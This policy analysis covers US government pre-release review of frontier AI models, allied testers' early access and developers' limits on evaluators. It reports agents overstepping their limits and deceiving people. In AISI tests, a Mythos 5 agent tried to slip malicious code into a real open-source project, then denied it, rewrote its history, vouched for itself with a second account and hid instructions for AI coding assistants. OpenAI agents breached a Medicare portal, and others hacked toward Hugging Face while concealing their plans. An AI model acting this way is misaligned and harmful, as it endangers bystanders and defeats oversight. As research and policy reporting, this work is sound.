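Officials had until 1 August to design the framework. The finished document is dated 31 July, but they have not published it. Outsiders know about it mainly from Axios's reporting, which the non-profit Protect Democracy summarised in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security. During a 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and officials from several parts of the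 administration examine it.

The framework reportedly also restricts the developer's own employees from using the model during the review. This fits the patching-window argument well, because a careless or disloyal employee could do as much damage in San Francisco as in London. The restriction suggests that the aim is to keep the number of users small during repairs, and that foreigners are not the only people who have to wait.

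The framework doesn't cover models that anyone can download, so it cannot delay an attacker who uses one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer might decline to take part, or that the review might be too short to find the risks.

### Choosing the trusted partners

Until the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI themselves chose which organisations got early access to their cybersecurity models, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. In June, before the framework existed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer", according to a memo quoted by Gold (2026) in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

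*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported in July, citing two unnamed sources, that the administration was now deciding which companies could have the latest models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Both statements could be true. Between 25 June and 17 September, the government sent AI developers a series of messages naming partners it had cleared for access before release, taking the names from confidential customer lists. Developers therefore seem to propose partners, and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) clears them. This would give ONCD considerable control over early access without any formal power to approve a release.

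The White House has refused to disclose whether any foreign government is among the partners.

### GOLD EAGLE

A head start is useful only if somebody fixes the flaws the model finds. The order therefore created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House (2026) launched on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with companies that operate critical infrastructure and with open-source developers.

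Its software takes in reports of flaws, checks them and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Valid reports then go to VINCE, the platform CISA was already using to coordinate the disclosure of flaws. Removing duplicates matters because if ten banks run the same model on the same program, the program's maintainers may get ten reports of one flaw. Maintainers are already busy. Microsoft alone released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities in July.

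GOLD EAGLE is separate from the review of new models and does not require anyone to report to it, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The consultancy Luta Security argues that finding bugs was never the bottleneck. If that is right, the government's capacity to fix them matters more than its head start. That capacity has shrunk, as CISA has lost over 1,000 employees since the Trump administration began, Mother Jones reports. In the spring, the administration proposed cutting CISA's programmes by $700 million.

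A central store of unrepaired flaws is also an obvious target. A spy service that broke into it would get a list of ways into American systems without needing an advanced model to find them. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about concentrating model details and threat data in federal systems.

Recent break-ins make this risk hard to dismiss. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) lists several at US agencies in November, including one on an unclassified intelligence network in which attackers are believed to have used an AI-driven tool. Another affected the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury, which leads the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse. The list does not include GOLD EAGLE. Reviewing models at home first keeps sensitive findings away from foreign testers, but it gathers them in a government that has trouble protecting its own networks.

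### A worked example

Suppose a developer finishes a model on day 0, and the United States and an ally both run mail server software with the same undiscovered flaw. Each government needs 30 days with the model to find and fix the flaw. US agencies get the model immediately, and the ally gets it on day 30. The public release comes 13 days later, on day 43, which matches the time OpenAI took to move GPT-5.6 from limited preview to general release.

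| Day | Event | American systems | Allied systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | US agencies get the model | Flawed, but only the developer and US agencies have the model | Flawed, with the same protection |
| 30 | US repairs finish; the ally gets the model | Protected | Still flawed; the ally starts looking |
| 43 | Public release | Protected | Exposed to anyone who can misuse the public model |
| 60 | Allied repairs finish | Protected | Protected |

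If both governments had received the model on day 0, both would have finished on day 30, well before the public release. But the United States would have had to accept the risk that the ally's testers, or someone who had broken into their accounts, could find the flaw during those 30 days. Making the ally wait avoids that risk, but leaves the ally exposed to criminals and hostile states for 17 days, with only the public model's safeguards to stop them.

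The 17 days result from the short gap between the ally's access and the public release. If the developer waited until day 60 to release the model, the ally would finish its repairs in time and the policy would protect both countries. But the order doesn't require developers to wait for anyone's repairs, and a company that has already held a model back for a month will be keen to sell it.

### Whether allies can manage with the repairs alone

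Defenders of the policy can answer that an ally needs the patch, not the model. If US agencies report the flaw on day 10 and the program's maker publishes a fix on day 20, British ministries can install it as soon as American agencies can. The two governments already cooperate on vulnerability disclosure. CISA and the NSA issued joint guidance on it with British, Dutch and Japanese cybersecurity bodies on 15 July, the day after GOLD EAGLE's launch, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

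This answer works well for products that both countries use, such as Microsoft's. It works less well for a system that only the ally runs, such as software written for its tax office, because American agencies have little reason to search it for flaws. The NSA also spies on foreign networks, so it may sometimes prefer to leave a flaw unfixed. There is no public evidence that it has done so with a flaw that a new model found, but an ally could not easily check.

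Attackers can also use a published patch to locate the flaw, so an ally that hears about the flaw only on day 20 has to install the fix very quickly. American agencies would have known since day 10 and could already have tested the fix or disconnected their most sensitive machines. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a British government spokesperson responded to the ONCD request by saying that the risks "do not stop at national borders". That is true of widely used software, so the policy is fair to allies only if Washington warns them about flaws as soon as it finds them. Officials have not promised this in anything they have published about the framework.

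### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government in the United States, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. Its request covered the rules, the participants and the legal basis, but not the classified tests that determine which models the framework covers. It sued ONCD and three other bodies on 1 September.

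According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and companies the government excludes cannot find out why. The complaint also raises the possibility that favouritism gives some companies or countries special access. The White House had gone through the framework with selected companies on 4 August, so it was willing to show the text to some outsiders.

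TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports the White House's argument that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could involve classified information. One official conceded in August that the framework was unclassified, but said this "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of withheld documents. The government withheld the seven-page framework under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 of the Act, and a seven-page draft of the executive order from May under Exemption 5. The other 28 records are the messages to AI developers about trusted partners, withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4.

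Exemption 1 protects national security information, and the government warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage". Exemption 3 applies when another law requires secrecy, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice.

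The case for secrecy is strongest for the 28 messages, because a spy service could use a list of trusted partners to choose which companies to attack first. It is weaker for the framework. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, so its use here is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless somebody classified the text later or the official was wrong. A seven-page document might contain a few sensitive passages, but the government says it cannot separate out any part for release.

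Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims. For now, Britain cannot learn from any published rule whether it counts as a trusted partner, whether its wait is limited to 30 days or whether it will be told about flaws while it waits. Publishing the answers would not help anyone break into an American system.

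## The case for giving allied testers early access

The British government, AISI and the European Commission have between them made three arguments for letting allies test American models before release. They argue that a second team of testers finds faults that the first team misses, that allies suffer too when a model does harm, and that a government cannot prepare for a model it has never seen. Two incidents in the summer of 2026, one at AISI and one in Australia, provide some evidence on the first two claims.

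### What a second team adds

A second team of testers is more useful the more its methods differ from the first team's. Suppose American and British testers each miss one dangerous fault in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both teams will miss the same fault only one time in 25. If they run identical tests, the second team adds nothing and one fault in five still gets through. Real teams fall somewhere between these two cases.

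AISI and CAISI work differently, which is an advantage for catching faults. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of standard methods across the two institutes. The objection is understandable, because a developer can't easily compare results from different tests.

AISI also seems to be the stronger institute. In May it had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million for the year. The two sums may not cover the same period, but the gap is large. AISI's testers had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tried, and took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. If AISI can start testing only after release, the public uses the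 faulty version while the company fixes it.

In 2024, AISI gave a further reason for governments to test models: state bodies have the expertise to use national security information in their evaluations. This sets AISI apart from private evaluators, but not from CAISI, which can call on specialists from other US agencies. For this reason to support giving AISI access as well, Britain would have to know something that the Americans don't, and outsiders can't judge how often that happens. AISI's knowledge also has gaps, since its researchers do not learn how companies train their models.

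Private evaluators can also provide a second look. OpenAI's agents hacked through several systems for two months before reaching Hugging Face, and nobody noticed. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes how researchers from METR and Redwood Research then investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR reported how the agents had coordinated their plans and tried to keep them secret. This is good evidence for letting outsiders investigate, but both organisations are American, so it doesn't show that the outsiders have to come from an allied government.

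### AISI's incident of 28 July

AISI's best example comes from a late-July exercise that compared two cyber ranges, one of them new. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an AI agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the testers ran seven models on the ranges a total of 122 times, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

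AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to find out what a capable attacker could do with each model. Such an attacker could download tools and might find a way past the classifiers. Neither model is sold in this form.

In ten of the runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond their task. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run by GPT-5.6 Sol. That means Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%).

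The comparison between the two models is less reliable than it looks because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. That agent left messages on the software site GitHub inviting other agents to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts, so the runs did not stay independent. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) adds that AISI has not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

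The most serious episode began when that agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. It found a software project whose name matched a keyword from the range's theme, which led it to a second developer whose email domain matched an address stored on the agent's own machine. Neither developer was connected to AISI. The agent reasoned, wrongly at every step, that if it slipped malicious code into software one of them maintained, an automatic update would carry the code onto a computer inside the range.

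The agent was much better at carrying out the plan. It submitted a working bug fix that hid malicious code and spent 34 hours trying to get it accepted. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the history of its changes and used a second account to vouch for its own work. It also hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a GitHub post. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

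AISI said it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. A developer would want to know this about its model. Anthropic thanked AISI for its leadership on the incident, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026).

However, the discovery came seven weeks after Anthropic launched Mythos 5. AISI had also tested the model before the launch, but it called the July behaviour new, so its earlier tests presumably revealed nothing so clear. The incident is therefore better evidence for giving a second team continuing access than for giving it access before release. Earlier access gives testers more time to see rare behaviour, but they may still miss it.

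### Whether an American tester would have found the same

AISI says that open internet access and disabled classifiers had been common practice in frontier evaluations, and CAISI also tests models with reduced safeguards, so nothing in the set-up was specifically British. An American team that gave Mythos 5 the same freedom and an equally hard task might well have seen similar behaviour.

Something similar happened at Irregular, a cybersecurity firm evaluating OpenAI's models. Mint reports that the testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. GPT-5.6 Sol then exploited a basic vulnerability in a real website. According to OpenAI, the model took the site to be part of the simulation.

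METR (2026), by contrast, reported at the end of August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties after an initial scan of its own evaluations. So a competent American team could run its usual tests and miss the behaviour. But the scan was only a first pass, and METR's tests may have given the agents fewer opportunities.

AISI's result was also partly due to chance. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable unless it went beyond the intended task. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although some agents did so even when they had all the instructions they needed. Nobody would have planned that mistake. A second team makes different choices and different mistakes, and both put a model in situations that the first team didn't think of.

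That argument favours more testers of any nationality. An allied government's team adds some independence, since it neither sells the model nor answers to the government that hosts the developer. AISI published its account a week after the alarm. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better, and independence matters more on that question. If those models behaved well because they recognised a test, the result is a poor guide to how they will act elsewhere. A company has a commercial interest in crediting its training, so it helps if someone else examines the same behaviour.

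### The risk to people outside the test

The same incident can also be used to argue against giving more teams access. AISI exposed two strangers to the danger it was trying to measure. According to The Hacker News, if the maintainer had accepted the code, it would have compromised the project's developers and anyone who later downloaded its installers. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

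AISI was partly at fault for how it ran the test. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also had no dedicated live monitoring of the evaluation. The unsanctioned behaviour started on 25 July, and AISI noticed only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of discovering the activity.

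Each additional testing team is another place where an agent could reach outside systems, and a team that receives a model early knows less about how it behaves. This risk of allied access is separate from the risk of leaks, but it isn't a reason to prefer American testers. Jose and Thomas (2026) note in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which their own agents reached outside systems. A developer would have better grounds for requiring every tester, wherever it is based, to meet the same containment standard.

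AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and changed how it runs them, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and real-time monitoring can flag or block an agent that goes out of scope. AISI also redesigned its evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and promised extra checks that each challenge can be solved by the intended route. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, said that AISI had made the changes it promised and could resume most of its work.

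These measures match the causes AISI identified, but they need an outside check because AISI was judging its own mistakes. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, whose scope the two were still discussing.

The pause also affects how much Britain lost when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. AISI's riskiest cyber tests were still on hold when the model launched on 1 September, so AISI could not have run them before the launch even if it had received the model. Its other work evidently continued, since it tested GPT-6 Astra at about the same time.

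### The Medicare portal breach

The British government said in September that the risks of AI do not stop at national borders. One example was an OpenAI agent's break-in to a government website in June, which Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had just announced.

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI had asked it to research government spending per person on skin medicines in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

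An OpenAI agent used the portal's public reporting page to run commands on its server without a password, retrieving internal files and writing its own. The portal holds only aggregated data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed at a parliamentary hearing in October that its agents had accessed data within at least five Australian federal and state websites.

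Documents the government tabled in parliament in November show how slowly news of the breach spread. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Information about the notice to the signals agency comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Who had learned of the breach |
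|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | Nobody, as far as is known |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public | Still only OpenAI, because nobody reads the email that day |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check | Its cybersecurity team |
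| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | The signals agency |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | The central government |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | The public |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach, then waited about four more weeks before telling anyone in Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, during that wait, and said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny.

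In the email, OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords and keys. The company's later statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have discovered this in the meantime, but the difference matters to an agency deciding which passwords to replace.

Australia's own defences did little better. They did not detect the intrusion, and Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the email. The warning then took another nine days to get from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office.

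The breach is strong evidence that an American model can harm an ally, but weaker evidence for early access. OpenAI never meant to release this model, so no government would have received it for pre-release testing. An American review before release would not have caught the problem either. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) acknowledges that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. To protect itself against those risks, an ally would need prompt reports of incidents inside the company, which testing a nearly finished model doesn't provide.

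Allied testing could still give a general warning. The Australian agent and the one in AISI's July tests each had open internet access and a task it couldn't complete, and each found a route that nobody had authorised. If testers see that kind of persistence in a new model, they can tell allied governments to strengthen public websites before many more agents visit them. In this case the warning would have come too late, because the breach happened more than a month before AISI's discovery.

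Australia's demands since then have been about when and how it is notified. Albanese said that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government and did so in an unacceptable way. A task force is examining whether the company broke the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government is also reviewing what AI companies should have to report, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. It plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome mandatory reporting. In the meantime, OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

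### Preparing for a model before it arrives

Early access can help a government judge how much time its defenders will have. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April, and AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely. That spring AISI also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours. British security agencies can use a result like that to decide how quickly organisations must install security fixes. Without access to the model, they would have to rely on what the developer or the US government chose to tell them.

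To repair British systems, somebody has to use the model to look for flaws in them, as US agencies did with Mythos on their own classified networks. Measuring how well a model attacks a simulated network doesn't find the flaws in a real one, so British ministries and companies need access as well as AISI.

The Cabinet Office appears to have been considering this wider problem. In August it ordered an urgent assessment of the risks if ordinary users, including British companies, lost access to the newest models, according to Minval, an Azerbaijani news site that follows reporting by the Financial Times. This was before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, so the more likely cause is the June directive, which had briefly cut off every foreign user. The assessment's conclusions are not publicly known. The order suggests that ministers thought a loss of access was plausible, but it is not evidence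 of how much damage such a loss would do.

Mythos 5.1 added to the concern. A British government source said national security officials feared the start of a trend in which AISI would no longer receive the most advanced models. Officials also worried that Britain's economy would suffer if the country fell behind in access. Some of this worry eased in October, when AISI regained early access. By then it was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

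The European Commission responded to the June directive by warning that security was a common concern and that measures should not discriminate against partners, Minval reports. This is a strong objection to the directive, which barred people from two models because of their nationality and so put a French hospital in the same position as a hostile spy service. The objection is harder to apply to the White House's September request, under which American testers would go first and allies would follow. The mail server flaw example showed that going second hurts allies mainly when the public release comes before they can finish their repairs.

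In October, 20 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says that Norway and Finland led the effort and that the signatories included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. It describes the statement as only a call to action. Controlling models is a different aim from testing them early, so the statement shows that many governments are uneasy, but not that they all want the early access that AISI has.

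A shared demand for access would also raise the question of who counts as an ally. Some of the signatories are not democracies, and few governments have a testing institute with AISI's staff or record. All 21 signatories could argue that allies suffer the harm, but only those with a capable team could argue that a second team finds more faults. An American official could accept both arguments and still refuse to send an unreleased model to 21 recipients. Britain did not sign the statement. It regained its access that month by dealing directly with Washington, which is easier for a country whose testers the developers already find useful.

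## The case for letting developers limit what outsiders learn

Britain regained its early access in October, but American developers still decide how much outside testers learn. Testers can question a model for weeks without finding out how the company trained it, how well the company monitors its own agents or what earlier versions did wrong. Developers argue that some of this has to stay secret even from safety evaluators. Evaluators accept much of that secrecy, but in 2026 METR found more than once that material withheld from the public affected its conclusions.

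### Why developers hold information back

Developers worry most that an evaluator will pass a secret to a competitor. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both feared outside staff working in their offices would do this. Even an honest evaluator could do so. Few organisations can assess a frontier model, so the same ones work for several developers, and a researcher who has seen how one company solved a training problem can't forget it when talking to another. A government tester who later takes a job in industry poses the same risk.

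In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms were halving the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. If that pace still holds, a rival that learned four months' worth of a company's ideas would need about 29% less computing power, saving roughly $290 million on a billion-dollar training run.

Other details would be more useful to an intruder than to a competitor. If a company published a list of the actions its monitoring misses, someone who had taken over one of its agents would know how to avoid detection. Attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave programs access to publicly released models, and someone later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that nobody reached anything sensitive, but the theft would have been much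 more serious if the key had given access to an unreleased model without safeguards.

METR (2026) takes considerable care with developers' secrets. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on an evaluation can read the model's answers. METR also warns staff against confirming that they don't have access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what they do have access to. These rules should reduce accidental leaks, but researchers will still remember what they learn. Reuters' sources said the companies had discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring those evaluators from working at another developer at the same time. Under the second measure, an evaluator could still move to a rival afterwards.

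Developers can also argue that weaker protection would leave outsiders knowing less. Access is largely voluntary, so a company that expects to find its secrets in a public report can show evaluators less or not invite them. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, said the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. That supports the developers' argument, but it also means that a company can affect what evaluators publish even if it removes nothing from the report.

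### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October, Anthropic announced the most generous terms it had given any evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

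Anthropic withholds architectural details because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company will generally try to share them, after an internal review, when an assessment really needs them. The six evaluators also work separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

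Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat better than it is, because Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from them for its evaluations, research and engineering.

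Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans an intermediate level at which evaluators see more and can publish without approval. It told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models operate. That is a reasonable precaution against mistakes, but it gives Anthropic the most control over new evaluators, who have the least standing to complain.

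### OpenAI's terms and the October negotiations

OpenAI says it has let outside testers try early versions of its models since GPT-4. In 2026 it went further and tried embedded evaluation. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the company's devices never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions.

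In mid-November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to act as embedded assessors. All four study how AI models behave or work internally. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their editorial independence a few days later. Yet Reuters' sources said that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have softened. A contract that Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's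 consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but they matter more when the confidential information is also evidence that a model is dangerous.

The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its work with evaluators, and that the evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. The terms announced since fit these replies better than the positions Reuters' sources described, though the companies may have changed their minds under pressure. More than 200 researchers had signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. In September, President Trump and AI executives signed a White House accord that also called for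 independent evaluation but set no rules for it.

| Arrangement | What evaluators could see | Developer's control over publication | Could evaluators disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review for Anthropic, published in October | The internal risk report | Veto and unlimited redaction | METR disclosed that there were none |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, published in November | Internal measurements, documents and interviews | Redaction of anything non-public | Yes, and whether they mattered to the findings |
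| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Nearly what risk staff see, without architecture | Redaction in narrow categories, no veto | Yes, and dispute them |
| Pilot at OpenAI, July and August | Code, documents and some staff | Public summary only, with redactions | Not independently |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Redaction of confidential information; requests for delay | Yes for major redactions, if OpenAI follows its stated practice |

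### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dispute with three of its safety researchers shows how hard it can be to distinguish working with an evaluator from leaking. In September 2026, security staff asked Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of telling an outside researcher about its models' internal designs. About a week later it fired all three, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

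Balesni said that OpenAI's investigators named the suspected leaker as Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood. Some of the researchers' contact with Greenblatt was official. Balesni said that OpenAI had authorised a conversation with him and, by Balesni's account, a proposal with the company's secrets removed was sent to him afterwards. The proposal asked AI companies not to adopt designs that would prevent people from reading a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. Korbak was on the OpenAI team helping METR investigate the Hugging Face hack, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's internal Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

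On 1 September, the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company began investigating the leak.

OpenAI says the investigation found violations of "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that the company did not fire anybody for raising safety concerns. Its security staff had found that some of the researchers used disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

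The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni and Korbak recall company leaders citing the disappearing messages, which Korbak describes as basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so the reason for Wang's dismissal remains unclear. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

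No public evidence establishes who was right. Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI may be unable to prove its reasonable suspicion, and the researchers can't easily support their denial. A channel that kept records and had both organisations' approval would have protected everyone. Korbak has called for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, and says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If that fear is common, embedded evaluators will learn less from staff, whatever access their contracts promise. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would be hard to combine with the proposal to have company employees watch evaluators at work.

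The case also shows why architecture is awkward to exclude. OpenAI considers its designs among its most valuable secrets, but they determine whether anybody can read a model's reasoning and notice that it is planning something it shouldn't. An evaluator who cannot learn about a change in architecture may discover that a monitoring method no longer works only after it has failed.

### What the withheld examples changed

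Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on its models raised the rating of the risk from misalignment (behaviour contrary to what people intend) from "very low" to "low", as ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* reports. METR read the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded that the risk was probably low, but the withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

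Someone who read only the public report could therefore have reached the right rating for the wrong reason. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities, and gave less credit to safeguards or training. Good monitoring might still work on a somewhat stronger model, but limited ability stops being a protection as soon as the model improves, so a foreign government relying on the public text might expect the low rating to last longer than METR would.

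Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since accounts of what its monitoring missed could help somebody evade it. Although Anthropic had the right to veto the review, it made no redactions and let METR tell readers that the public evidence was too favourable. Jurkovic and colleagues also wrote that Anthropic's report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". So a developer with complete legal control over a review can still allow harsh criticism. METR (2026) had similarly found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

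Readers still can't tell how much weaker the monitoring was, or whether they would have agreed with METR. METR's employees can't informally provide the missing details either, because under its confidentiality policy they are not supposed to use non-public information when commenting on companies.

A second review shows more precisely what the public was missing. Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of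 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

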